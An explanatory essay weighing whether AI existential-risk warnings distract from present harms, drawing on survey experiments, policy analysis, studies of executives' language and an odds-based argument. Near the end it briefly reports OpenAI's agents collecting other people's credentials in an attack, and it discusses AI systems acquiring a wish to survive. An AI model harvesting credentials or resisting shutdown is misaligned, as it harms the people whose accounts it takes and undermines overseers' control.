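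The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows their effect on ratings of *present* harms, which should be negative if the headlines distract people from those harms. The last column is roughly the chance of seeing an effect this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

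| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

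Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is the largest in the table and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it was worth checking again, but it disappeared in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and without a correction for that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by chance alone. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

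These are good experiments, but they only measure how five headlines affect people's answers in a single sitting. People can also report more worry about everything at once on a rating scale, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws this distinction and concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

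Swoboda and colleagues, who are philosophers, wrote out the premises of that institutional version. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, it helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and, if so, whether it would distract anyone.

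The paper finds largely unsupported the argument that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. Newsom, who vetoed the catastrophic risk bill, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. Joe Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Interest in AI ethics, measured by online searches and funding, held steady or grew. The paper acknowledges some tradeoffs. Removing biased text from training data, for example, helps with a present harm but might do nothing about loss of control.

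Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. His job is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it holds up fairly well. Its weakest point is that it shows governments did something about present harms, but not that they wouldn't have done more otherwise.

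### Studies of executives' language

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted groups of related words by year and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

Mentions of "safe" and "safety" on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and mentions of "risk" rose from 45 to 386. Mentions of "ethics" and its variants rose from none to seven. The word appears most in an article announcing a new compliance officer, because it was part of his old job title at Uber.

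The jump came after ChatGPT's release, so it could equally reflect OpenAI warning of danger once it had something to sell or needing to keep millions of new users safe. The totals are raw counts, so they rise if OpenAI publishes more. They can't settle the distraction question, because an article about protecting children counts toward "safety" just as one about extinction does.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences by whether they expressed or challenged the doctrine, an excessive faith in technology. For example, a sentence that promises prosperity for all mankind through technology gets one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for utopian promises. He then calculated how far each text leaned toward or against the doctrine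 and how much it mixed the two positions. A text that scored 30 points for the doctrine and 10 against it would lean toward it by 20, with a balance of 33%.

Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of views, which grew further apart after ChatGPT while faith in technology generally increased. A common pattern was to acknowledge a risk only as a preamble to proposing more technology. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of a sales pitch in executives' writing, and Nikesh Arora's plan to have AI supervise AI agents follows the same pattern. But Pérez-Urbina calls his scores rough guides, not measures of what anyone believes, and readers can't tell from a text whether its author used a preamble strategically. The texts also predate Amodei's call to slow down, which proposes less technology for a while rather than more.

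Some of the language that sounds like marketing to outsiders is probably how AI professionals make sense of a confusing job. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic. They found three recurring debates: whether people design AI's abilities or they emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up. Professionals used these ways of framing AI to keep up with new information, explain their work to family and colleagues, and decide who was responsible for its consequences.

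### An interested speaker can be right

Suppose the worst about the labs' motives. The risk would still be whatever it is. Odds make this easier to see:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose someone initially estimates a 5% chance that the danger is real. If a lab would issue the same warning either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. If the lab would certainly warn about a real danger but would also do so 60% of the time without one, the estimate should rise to about 8%. A self-interested warning therefore deserves little weight, but it would be a reason to lower the estimate only if labs were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

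People on the other side of the debate also have financial interests. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he argued that current problems with AI deserve full attention, and Jensen Huang sells chips to the companies whose critics he dismisses. If a financial interest were enough to refute the warnings, it would refute their claims too.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats predictions of technological doom as a recurring social pattern, with overpopulation and global warming as earlier examples, but says readers should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from how the idea spreads. A poor record of past predictions is a reason to demand better evidence, but that record shouldn't be expected to include a correct prediction of extinction, since no one would be left to keep it.

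Seymour's argument about the danger itself is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He thinks people describe regularities in its behavior as goals, then start treating those goals as causes that could produce new ones, such as a wish to survive. This is a fair warning about loose language. But a badly wired thermostat can overheat a house without having goals, and OpenAI's agents collected other people's credentials whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drove them. Researchers don't need to settle what goals are to test whether later systems would behave worse.

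Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting a lab's motives. AISI measured Mythos's hacking ability for the British government, software maintainers repaired the flaws Mythos found, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own agents. There is no comparable independent evidence for Hubinger's 10% estimate, so readers can only examine his reasons.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking for evidence. He worries that people will stop listening to the warnings, because he calls the threat of AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "very real". As in the fable, a warning can be true even when the person giving it has raised false alarms before, so someone else needs to check it.
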